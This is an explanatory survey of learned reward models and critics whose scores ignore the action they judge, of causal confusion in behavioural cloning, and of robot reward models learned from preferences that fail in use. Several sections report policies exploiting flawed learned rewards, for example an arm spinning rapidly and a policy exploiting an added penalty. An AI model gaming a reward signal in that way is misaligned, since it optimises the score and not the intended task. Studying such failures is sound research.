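# Reward models and critics that ignore the action they judge

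## What it means for a score to ignore the action

Many AI systems learn what to do from a score that another AI system computes. For example, a second model may score each answer a chatbot writes during training, or estimate how far each movement a robot makes during practice has advanced its task. The score should depend on what the system did, but some learned scorers respond mostly to the situation the system was in. They give high scores when things are going well and low scores when things are going badly, so they predict success and failure accurately on average. But they give nearly the same score to a good and a bad choice made in the same situation. Such a scorer can pass the usual accuracy checks and still be of little use for deciding which choice to make.

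### The agent and the models that score it

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model agent to do chores in a simulated household, where it reads descriptions of its surroundings and types commands. One chore is to clean a plate and put it in a cabinet. The agent may find the plate and pick it up, but then put it away without washing it. It receives a reward only at the end of the attempt, 1 if it finished the chore within 40 steps and 0 if it did not. A 0 applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't identify which step caused the failure.

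The *policy* is the system that chooses the actions, here the language model that types the commands. The *action* is what the scorer judges. Here it is one command, but in other settings it can be a robot movement, a step of reasoning, a call to a software tool or a whole written response. The *context* is everything else the scorer receives. For the household agent, this is the chore, the latest observations and commands, and the options now available. Researchers usually call the context the *state* in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and the *prompt* in work on chatbots.

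A *reward model* is a learned function that scores an action in a context, usually after training on human or AI judgments. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) surveys how developers use these scores. They train the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely, or they leave the policy unchanged and use *best-of-N*, which samples N candidates and picks the one with the highest score.

A *critic* is a learned function that predicts how much reward is still to come, either from a state or from a state and an action. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* compares reward models and critics in language-model training. The reward model learns from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The critic, which Lambert calls a value function, learns by regression, which moves its prediction towards the reward that followed.

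### State value, action value and advantage

Critics estimate precisely defined quantities, each of which is defined for a particular policy. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard definitions.

- The state value V(x) is the reward to expect from context x onwards if the policy carries on as usual.
- The action value Q(x,a) is the reward to expect if the agent first takes action a in context x and the policy then carries on as usual.
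- The advantage is the difference between them, A(x,a) = Q(x,a) − V(x).

When the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, with no discounting, V and Q are probabilities of success, and the advantage is how much one action changes that probability.

Suppose the household agent is holding the dirty plate, and that going to the sink leads to success 90% of the time while going straight to the cabinet leads to success 10% of the time. Suppose also that the policy picks the sink 60% of the time and the cabinet otherwise. The state value is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, so the sink has an advantage of +0.32 and the cabinet has one of −0.48. The state value is accurate and would help someone track how the chore is going, but it is the same whichever command the agent types next.

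Schulman and colleagues say that the advantage measures whether an action is better or worse than the policy's default behaviour. Training needs it because a training step should make better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely. The state value is only the baseline for this comparison.

### Preferences between two actions

Reward models for chatbots seldom have success probabilities to learn from. Their data are mostly comparisons: a person or an AI judge reads two responses to one prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response a has a score r(x,a) in context x, and that the probability of a judge preferring a to a′ is

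P(a over a′ | x) = exp(r(x,a)) / [exp(r(x,a)) + exp(r(x,a′))] = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a′)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the loss −log σ(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)) over many recorded comparisons, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. If the scores are 2 and 1, the first response is preferred with probability σ(1), about 73%, and the probability is the same if they are 102 and 101. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when the difference between them depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy in the standard training set-up, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away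 from the starting model.

*Pairwise training* fits scores so that the preferred of two examples gets the higher one. When both examples answer the same prompt, this leaves the general level of that prompt's scores undetermined. *Pointwise training* fits each score to a target number, such as a rating or a record of success or failure, so it does penalise a wrong level. Training a model to get this level right is one way its scores come to ignore the action.

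### The two parts of a score

The level and the differences deserve separate names. One can write any score as

r(x,a) = b(x) + d(x,a),

where b(x) is a part that the context fixes and that all actions there share, and d(x,a) is the part that depends on the action.

The split of the score into b(x) and d(x,a) is not unique, because adding a constant to b and subtracting it from d leaves their sum unchanged. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem in a critic with one output for the state value and another for the advantages. Their network resolves it by subtracting the mean advantage over the available actions from the advantage output. Similarly, we can define b(x) as the average score of the candidate actions, so that d(x,a) averages to zero in every context. If the average weights each action by how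 often the policy takes it, and the score equals the true action value, then b is the state value and d is the advantage.

The choice among actions in one context depends only on d. A scorer is *action-insensitive* when, compared with the real differences between the actions, its d is too small or puts them in the wrong order. A wrong order directly harms the choice, while a d that is too small leaves it to rounding and noise.

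*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) applies the same split to a real scorer, the language model GPT-5, which graded chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The data were 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, with four answers to each prompt and a reference score for every answer. Over all answers, the grades correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. Subtracting each prompt's mean from both lowered the correlation to 0.27. Choosing the top-graded answer to each prompt, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.

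The grades and the reference scores agreed mostly because of differences between prompts. These differences accounted for 74% of the variance in the grades and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. d was not obviously too small, since differences between answers to the same prompt made up a larger share of the variance in the grades (26%) than in the reference scores (19%). But much of that variation in the grades had little to do with which answer was better. The grader used only about 20 distinct grades, and two thirds of the paired answers tied.

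The context part b can hold information that is useful for some decisions. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studies one such decision, in which someone pools responses to many prompts and keeps the best 30% as training data. Adding a function c(x) of the prompt to the score doesn't affect comparisons between responses to the same prompt, but it raises or lowers all of a prompt's responses relative to those for other prompts, so it can change which responses are kept. When an estimate of each prompt's average score was subtracted from its responses' scores, the responses selected using six open reward models were less helpful by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

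On HelpSteer2, another set of human ratings, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the score variance in the same six models, but almost none of the variance in the human ratings. That looks like a surplus of b, but Modrzejewski and Radzikowski caution that the share alone does not determine which model selects better responses. This follows from the algebra, since a large c(x) can push the share close to 100% without changing any choice within a prompt.

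### Three contexts, two actions each

A score can predict success well and still not help an agent choose between actions, as this example with invented numbers shows. An agent faces an easy chore, one with roughly even odds of success, and a hard one. Each chore has two possible actions, and the first is always ten percentage points more likely to succeed.

| Context | Action | True chance of success | Scorer | Context average | Action part plus 0.5 |
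|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | first | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Easy | second | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Even | first | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Even | second | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Hard | first | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Hard | second | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

*Explained variance*, a common measure for the scorer in the fourth column, is the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for. The true chances average 0.5, and their squared distances from that average add up to 0.655. The scorer's squared errors add up to 0.0176, which is 2.7% of 0.655, so it explains about 97% of the variance.

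The scorer also ranks the entries well overall, but it does poorly when comparing actions within a context. The six entries make 15 pairs, and the scorer orders 13 of them correctly. These include all twelve pairs that compare different contexts. The other three pairs each compare the two actions in one context, and the scorer is right about the even chore but wrong about the easy and hard ones. Its *same-context ranking*, which measures how often a scorer puts the better action first when all the candidates belong to one context, is therefore one in three.

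An agent that always took the higher-scored action would succeed in 48.3% of attempts, averaged over the three chores. Choosing by coin toss would give 50%, and always choosing the better action would give 55%. The error is in d, since b is exactly right at 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. The size of d is 0.01 when it should be 0.05, and its sign is wrong for two of the three chores.

The last two columns show two extreme scorers. One would return each context's average, ignoring the action, and would explain 97.7% of the variance, slightly more than the scorer under examination. The other would return only the true action part, with 0.5 added to every score. It would explain 2.3% of the variance but would pick the better action in every context.

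Why did the order survive in the even context and fail in the others? *From Outcomes to Steps* supplies the arithmetic.

This 2026 paper's analysis of how critics for language agents select actions shows that if a critic's scores can be off by as much as B, it can rank two actions in the wrong order when their true values are no more than 2B apart. Collecting more attempts does not fix this. In the table, the scorer is off by 0.06 for the easy and hard chores, and twice 0.06 exceeds the true gap of 0.10. For the even chore it is off by 0.04, which is too little to reverse the order.

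### The mirror fault

A scorer can also fail in the opposite way by being *context-insensitive*, meaning that its output changes too little when only the context changes. In the extreme case, the score depends only on the action, r(x,a) = g(a). Such a scorer might correctly rate "go to the sink" highly while the agent holds a dirty plate, but rate it just as highly once the plate is clean.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the usual way of training reward models can widen the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses while neglecting the prompt. The resulting model may generalise poorly to prompts and responses unlike those in its training data.

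Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested reward models for mathematics by deleting the question and leaving only the worked solution. The scores and the choices based on them changed little. When one small reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four problem sets was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the solver alone.

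This does not prove that the model ignored the questions. When Xu and colleagues replaced the question or changed its numbers, the scores moved more than when they removed the question. A worked solution also tends to repeat enough of the problem that a reader can check much of the solution without seeing the question. But the result does show that selecting answers well on ordinary test problems is weak evidence that a scorer compares the answer with the question.

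Scorers can have other faults besides these two. For example, a scorer of the form b(x) + g(a) adds a rating of the situation to a rating of the action. Its output changes with both the context and the action, so a crude check for either fault would find nothing. But it ranks the actions in the same order in every context. The sink should rank first when the plate is dirty and the cabinet when it is clean, so this scorer must get one of the two wrong. In a good d, the action's effect on the score must vary with the context.

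### When a score may ignore the action

Sometimes the actions have the same effect, and then equal scores are correct. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with Enduro, a car-racing video game in which steering left or right matters only when a collision is close. They traced which parts of the screen most affected each output of their critic. The state-value output depended on the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage output depended little on the picture when the road ahead was clear, but strongly when a car was immediately in front.

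Small differences between actions can be correct and still matter. Wang and colleagues trained a conventional critic on another game, Seaquest, and found an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best actions, while the average state value was about 15. Such a small gap isn't necessarily a fault, because in most games a single move changes the final score very little. But it means that an error much smaller than the scores is enough to reorder the actions. Whether d is too small therefore depends on the true differences, so we can't judge it from the scores alone.

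The other legitimate case is a scorer that receives the state resulting from the action. A state-value critic has no input for the action, so it returns one number for the agent holding the dirty plate, whatever the agent does next. But it can correctly return different numbers for the state after the agent has gone to the sink and the state after the agent has opened the cabinet. If no reward arrives in between, the expected change in state value from one step to the next equals the advantage. If the step carries its own reward or penalty, that must be included, as in Schulman and colleagues' expression r + V(x′) − V(x), where x is the current state and x′ is the next. The next state must also record whatever the action changed. If the text the critic receives does not show that the plate was washed, the critic cannot account for the washing.

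Gao and colleagues tried this with the household agent. At every step the policy proposed four commands, and they ran each distinct command for one step in a copy of the environment. The agent then took the command whose resulting state had the highest value. Its success rate was 70.4%, compared with 56.9% when it took the command the policy had proposed most often. When a second model predicted the result of each command instead of the command being run in the copy, the success rate was 66.4%.

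The critic's comparisons were still far from reliable. It correctly ordered 57% of 195 pairs of commands with different estimated chances of success, and the median gap between its two values was 0.008. Each command's estimate came from only three continuations, so some of the apparent mistakes may be due to noise in the estimates. In 12 of the pairs, one command succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ordered 11 of those correctly.

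## Imitation policies that copied the previous action

A learned model can predict well on held-out data and still fail in use because it relies on the wrong part of its input. This is well studied in *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns from recordings of an expert rather than from rewards. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that giving the network extra information can improve its predictions on recordings kept out of training but make the policy worse at the task.

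### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues introduce the problem with an imagined car. A camera films the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns from the whole image, and another from the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well in the recordings. On the road, the network trained without the dashboard drives well because it learned to brake for pedestrians, while the other drives badly because it learned to brake when the light is on.

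Suppose the expert brakes for 20 frames in a row out of every 200, and the light in each frame shows whether the expert was braking one frame earlier. A network that copies the light is wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it, so it is right 99% of the time. It gets the same 99% on held-out recordings, because the expert drove in those too. When the network drives, however, the light shows the network's own last action. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake, and the light stays off.

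Causal confusion means treating something that merely accompanies the right decision as its cause. De Haan and colleagues describe it with a causal graph, in which X₁ to Xₙ are the parts of the current observation, A is the expert's current action, and Z is the previous observation and action together. Z has an arrow to every X, but only some of the Xs have an arrow to A. The pedestrian is one of these causes of A. The brake light has no arrow to A, so it is a nuisance variable. It still correlates with A in the recordings, because Z influences the light directly and influences A through the true causes.

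Once the policy is in control, its own actions feed into Z, and the brake light is no longer correlated with what the expert would do, but the pedestrian is still a reason to brake. A robust policy must therefore predict what the expert would do if someone *set* the observation to a given value, written P(A | do(X)), not just what the expert did when that observation occurred. For example, switching the brake light by hand would not change how the expert drives. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that gets all such predictions right must have the correct causal graph.

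### More information, worse play

To test the idea, "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compared identical networks trained on the same demonstrations, with and without the previous action in the observation. The tasks were MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In MountainCar and Hopper, the observation is a short list of numbers, to which either the previous action or random noise was added. In the Atari games, the screen either had a digit for the previous action printed in a corner or was left unchanged.

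All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The rewards of policies that did not receive the previous action as input approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies that did receive it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network that received the previous action played worse than the one that did not, despite having a lower validation loss.

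De Haan and colleagues added the misleading signal to these tasks themselves, so the results don't show how often it arises naturally. They turned to driving to address that question, because earlier researchers had repeatedly found that policies drove worse when given more history. They reproduce results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) for two policies trained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Both policies saw an overhead view of the road, and one also saw the car's recent path.

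| Input | Perplexity on held-out driving | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 6.49 ± 5.72 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 ± 0.78 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Perplexity here is the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, so lower is better. Distance is the average distance driven before the game's own driver had to step in. The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove only about half as far between interventions. Wang, Devin and colleagues had randomly disturbed the expert's driving so that the recordings would include recoveries from mistakes, but the problem remained. However, the ranges for collisions overlap, and the comparison does not show what the network took from the history. Copying is a plausible explanation, since the car's recent path reveals its recent steering and braking.

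Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, identified a more specific failure in another driving simulator. Their policy received the car's speed as an input. In the recordings, a stationary car, such as one at a red light, nearly always stays stationary in the next frame, so low speed predicts no acceleration. The trained policy stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. They called this the inertia problem. To reduce it, they also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the speed, so that the policy would depend less on the speed input.

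### Searching for the true causes

The recordings alone may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's current action, more than one of the two true causes did (0.377 bits). Controlling for the previous state and action did not help, because they almost entirely determine the current state, and all three values fell below 0.03 bits. De Haan and colleagues therefore let the learner experiment.

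They describe each candidate graph by a list G of zeros and ones, one for each part of the observation, where 1 means that the part is a cause. With n parts there are 2ⁿ candidates, too many to train a policy for each. Their method instead has four steps:

1. Train one network on the demonstrations, drawing a random G for each example. The network receives the observation with the excluded parts set to zero, together with G itself, and so learns a policy for every candidate.
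2. Choose a G, let its policy perform the task once, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from G. This gives each part of the observation a weight, which is high if policies that use that part tend to earn more.
4. Draw the next G with a probability proportional to exp(w·G), where w is the list of weights, and return to step 2. At the end, keep the most probable G.

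An observation with 30 parts has more than a billion candidate graphs. The linear model makes the search feasible because it has only one weight for each part, but it assumes that the parts contribute to the reward independently.

If an expert is available, the learner can question the expert instead of doing trial runs. It collects situations by running a mixture of its policies, finds those where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then scores each G by how well the policy for that G predicts the expert's answers. For the car, a useful question would be what to do when a pedestrian is ahead and the brake light is off.

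Trial runs worked better than asking the expert questions. On MountainCar and Hopper, they brought the reward close to that of a policy that had never seen the previous action after tens of runs, and the search identified the true causes. Asking questions closed only part of the gap, but it took far fewer expert answers than DAgger, a standard method that asks the expert about situations the learner reaches. DAgger took hundreds of answers to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. GAIL, which trains a policy until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, showed no sign of causal confusion on Hopper but needed about 1,500 runs.

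On the Atari games, a separate network first had to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, and this compression alone lowered the reward somewhat. Trial runs then fully made up for the misleading digit in Pong and UpNDown and helped in Enduro, but questioning the expert did not help. The method also needs inputs that separate causes from nuisances. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three numbers, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with questions. They had not yet tried the method on realistic driving.

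Some later remedies use other information. For example, *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the policy towards the causes of their actions.

### What carries over to scorers

These policies output actions rather than judge them, so they are not action-insensitive. The previous action that they copy is part of their context. But held-out accuracy hides both this copying and a scorer's insensitivity to the action, because it averages over many easy predictions. The driving policy's easy predictions are the frames where braking neither starts nor stops, and a scorer's are the comparisons between easy and hard contexts.

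The brake light misleads the network only once the network's own driving has changed the data, but a scorer that ignores the action can fail even in the contexts it trained on, as soon as someone uses it to choose between two actions.

The two problems also need different fixes. Masking the dashboard fixes the driving policy because the light was never a reason to brake, but masking the context would not fix a scorer, which needs the context to identify the best action. A scorer can still be tested the way de Haan and colleagues tested policies, by changing one part of the input, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the output changes as it should. Experiments on robots have shown that causal confusion can also arise in learned rewards.

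### Do large robot policies still do this?

Another common name for the fault, the copycat problem, comes from *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). Leaving past actions out of the input does not fix the problem, because a network can often infer them from a series of past observations, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out.

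Not all newer kinds of policy copy the previous action. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately a small network could predict each action from the previous one alone. On three simulated tasks, the actions of older regression policies were more predictable than the expert's. The paper also tested diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Their actions were much less predictable than the expert's, which rules out simple copying by these policies but not other shortcuts.

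A robot's readings of its own position are a close modern counterpart of the brake light. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, tested π0, a large policy whose inputs are camera images, instructions and the positions of the robot's joints and gripper. They closed the gripper too early while the robot was picking up a cup, so the gripper reading matched a successful grasp while the cameras showed an empty hand. The robot carried on to the destination in 46 of 50 trials. With the position readings set to zero, it did so in 17 of 50 and went back for the cup in the other 33. But success on the normal task also fell, from 70% to 40%, because the gripper reading gives the policy useful information even though it can mislead it. Masking the brake light does not have this drawback.

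In the brake-light arithmetic, all the errors occur when the action changes. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* They had a vision-only policy perform an assembly task and, for ten steps at a time, replaced its actions with those of a policy that also received the robot's position. The swap made little difference during steady movement but noticeably hurt performance when the robot had to locate its next target.

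Past observations can still make a policy worse. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on four real-robot tasks that require memory. Adding past observations lowered success on two of them, from 40% to 25% at putting two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and from 11% to zero at searching drawers for a key. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with nothing in its gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

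In one simulated task, the robot enters a seven-digit code and must keep track of how many buttons it has pressed. Mark and colleagues trained the policy to predict that number. The predictions improved on held-out expert demonstrations, but on the policy's own attempts, their accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the main problem is that expert demonstrations contain too few of the histories that a policy's own mistakes produce. Consistent with this, a policy with the full history matched their best method on a mug-swapping task once it had enough demonstrations.

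Broader training data may therefore help large policies. In *MEM*, Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) added memory to π0.6, a later model in the same series as π0. The model with memory matched the version without it on difficult manipulation tasks that don't require memory. The researchers credit their varied training data, which include imperfect attempts and internet videos, but did not test this explanation separately.

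The amount of history also matters. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, gave π0.5, the model between those two, up to 96 past readings of the robot's position in simulation. Long histories made it perform worse, especially on precise tasks such as turning knobs. But with eight readings, one version completed 39.0% of multi-stage tasks, compared with 30.8% when all eight were copies of the current reading, so the policy benefited from information about how the position had changed.

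*SimpleMemVLA* (2026) tests how the policy uses past video by editing that video while keeping the current observation, the instruction and the robot's position fixed. Hiding frames that the current decision depended on changed the robot's behaviour. In a task that involved counting completed pick-and-place moves, hiding a stretch of video with no such move did not change the count.

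## Robot rewards that predicted preferences well and still failed

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks. The models correctly predicted 93% to 98% of held-out preferences, but policies trained on the learned rewards did far worse than policies trained on the true reward. In two of the tasks, the policies trained on learned rewards succeeded in 10% of attempts or fewer.

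### Three tasks with a known reward

In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings food on a spoon to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a given spot on a person's arm. Each simulator has a reward function, which Tien and colleagues treated as the true reward. They used it to label the training comparisons and to judge the final policies, but they trained the reward model only on the labeled comparisons.

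To get runs of varying quality, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and then replaced some of its actions with random ones, at six rates from none to all. They paired each of 324 runs with every other, which gave 52,326 pairs, and labeled the run with the higher total true reward as preferred. They then used the Bradley-Terry loss to train a small neural network to score each combination of state and action, with a run's score being the sum of its steps' scores. They trained a new policy on the network's scores for a million steps. The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward. Test accuracy was measured on 1,770 pairs made from 60 other runs.

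| Task | Test accuracy | Policy trained on | Success rate | Total learned reward | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | learned reward | 0.100 | 45.0 | −42.7 |
| Reacher | 0.966 | true reward | 0.827 | 3.4 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | learned reward | 0.603 | 277.2 | −27.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | true reward | 0.990 | 124.0 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | learned reward | 0.013 | 16.6 | −47.2 |
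| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | true reward | 0.970 | 10.3 | 248.4 |

Reinforcement learning did find behaviour that earns a high learned reward, so failed training does not explain the bad policies. In Reacher, the learned-reward column shows that the policy trained on the learned reward collects 45.0 of it per run, while the policy that usually reaches the target collects only 3.4. The learned reward therefore scores the wrong behaviour above the correct one. The same is true of the other two tasks.

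HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, shows the opposite pattern. With the largest dataset, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, against 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the learned reward scored the first policy 191 and the second 816, so the failure came from the reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute the better learned reward to the task's simplicity, because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs.

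The high test accuracies are less surprising given what the pairs contained. A nearly perfect run and a nearly random one differ in many ways, so many different rules can tell them apart. Each label also applies to a whole run, not to one action in one state.

### What the rewards had learned

Tien and colleagues examined the rewards with *gradient saliency*, which measures how much the predicted reward rises when one input increases slightly while the others stay fixed. They computed this for every input at every step of a run by the trained policy.

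In Reacher, the action consists of the torques (turning forces) at the two joints, and the true reward at each step is

−‖fingertip − target‖ − ‖action‖².

The policy trained on the learned reward folded the arm and spun it very fast. The gradients of the learned reward show that it still penalised the torque at the first joint, which drives the spinning, but rewarded the torque at the second joint at nearly every step. It also had the wrong sign for one coordinate of the distance to the target. Most importantly, it gave a small positive weight to the speed of each joint, which the true reward does not use. Speed and reward were weakly correlated in the training data. The small weight was enough to favour spinning because a spinning arm reaches very high speeds.

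A correct penalty of −a² on the second torque has the gradient −2a, which is positive whenever the torque is negative, so a positive gradient is not an error in itself. Tien and colleagues judged it against the gradient of a reward trained without the misleading inputs, which was mostly negative. At most, then, the Reacher reward penalised the action too little, rather than ignoring it.

The weight on speed is part of b(x), the context part of the score. b(x) cancels when an agent compares two actions in the same state, but not here, because reinforcement learning sums the reward over a whole run and the torque applied now sets the joint speed at the next step. An error in b(x) can therefore also mislead an agent whose actions determine its later contexts.

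In Feeding, the misleading input, the signed difference between spoon and mouth along one axis, was one the reward needed. The true reward falls as the spoon gets farther from the mouth, whichever side it is on. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference predicted the labels about as well as the distance did. The learned gradient stayed positive when it should have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

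The Itch Scratching reward gave too much weight to the action. It had large positive gradients for two of the action's seven components, which move the last two joints of the arm, although the true reward only penalises large actions. The robot turned the end of its arm in a circle while trying to keep the tool near the itch. The gradients stayed roughly constant throughout the run, even though the usefulness of a movement depends on the state. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The learned reward was therefore close to the form b(x) + g(a), in which an action earns the same bonus in every state.

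Using more data, enlarging the network and removing irrelevant inputs did not produce a policy that could scratch. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a valid scratch had just happened.

### Irrelevant inputs, noisy labels and missing information

Reacher's true reward depends only on the offset from fingertip to target and the two torques. The reward network also received the target's coordinates and the angles and speeds of the joints. Removing all of these distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly with the number left in. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main problem was the spoon's offset from the mouth.

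Two simulated judges made labelling errors that led to far worse policies than error-free labels did, even though test accuracy was at least as high. One judge picked the preferred run at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which mislabelled just under 3% of pairs in one comparison. The other skipped pairs in which both runs were poor.

A comparison on the Feeding task helps explain this. Tien and colleagues used EPIC, a distance that depends on a chosen set of states and actions, to measure how far each learned reward was from the true one. On the reward model's training data, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels (0.136 against 0.165). On the states and actions that policies reached during reinforcement learning, the noisy-label reward was further away (0.164 against 0.130). A held-out test set drawn from the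 same source as the training data can't reveal this reversal.

Missing information had the largest effect. When the Feeding reward model received no information about the food, it put more weight on a joint angle and two components of the action. The robot then brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4% of the time. When the reward model had the information, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. (The main experiment's figure for Feeding was 60%, so results on this task vary a good deal between set-ups.) Only the reward model needed this information, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food.

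Two attempted repairs failed. The first penalised the policy for states and actions unlike those in the reward model's training data, but the policy exploited the penalty as well and performed even worse. The second labelled new runs from the current policy and retrained both the reward model and the policy in each of 50 rounds. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

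### Calm water in a grid world

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study the problem when the reward model learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. In three of them, the agent must walk to a goal while holding a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Agents in the recordings usually walk straight to the goal and stop there, so calm water predicts success. A reward for calm water would encourage the agent to stand still anywhere, which is the right action only at the goal. In the other three tasks, the goal is usually in one place or of one colour during training but not during testing.

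Their remedy, IMPEC, chooses the run whose rank would give the most information about the reward model's uncertain weights, then collects the comparisons needed to insert that run into a single ordered list. Each insertion also yields preferences that need no extra comparisons, because a run that beats the tenth on the list also beats the eleventh. The table gives average true returns over five training runs, with both methods allowed the same number of comparisons.

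| Task | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

The averages mostly reflect how often a run learned an entirely wrong goal. In a separate test with 25 runs each, IMPEC failed twice and the standard method six times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.082). With 1,500 comparisons, five times IMPEC's 300, the standard method became about as consistent as IMPEC. Chen and colleagues kept the labels nearly free of noise, and a wrong answer could do more harm in IMPEC because the method derives other preferences from it.

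### Giving the reason for a preference

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) added reasons in words to preference labels, which otherwise show only which run is better. In each of their simulated tasks, a robot must handle the larger of two cubes, which is always the same colour during training. A standard reward model for picking up the cube ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 54.0% when the researchers swapped the colours. A version that worked from camera images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

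Their method, ReCouPLe, represents each run as a list of numbers and splits it into a part aligned with the stated reason ("the cube is larger") and a remainder. Training requires the aligned part to explain the preference and the remainder to contribute equally to both runs' scores. With two tasks trained together, this raised picking accuracy after the colour swap from 60.0% to 82.0%. With four tasks, however, accuracy on pulling the cube was lower with reasons (86.0%) than without (90.7%). The reasons were generated automatically and were always correct.

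*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that learns from demonstrations instead of preferences. A language model reads the instruction and lists which parts of the state matter. Training then penalises the reward model if its output changes when random noise alters any other part. This matched or beat earlier language-conditioned rewards with up to 4.7 times less data, and also worked on a real robot arm. Deleting the unlisted inputs outright did poorly, probably because the language model sometimes left a relevant input off its list.

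### Reward models that watch video

Tien and colleagues used small networks with hand-chosen inputs. Current robot reward models are usually large vision-language models that take a video of the robot and the instruction as input. Many learn to predict progress by training on successful demonstrations, where the label for each frame is the fraction of the video that has elapsed.

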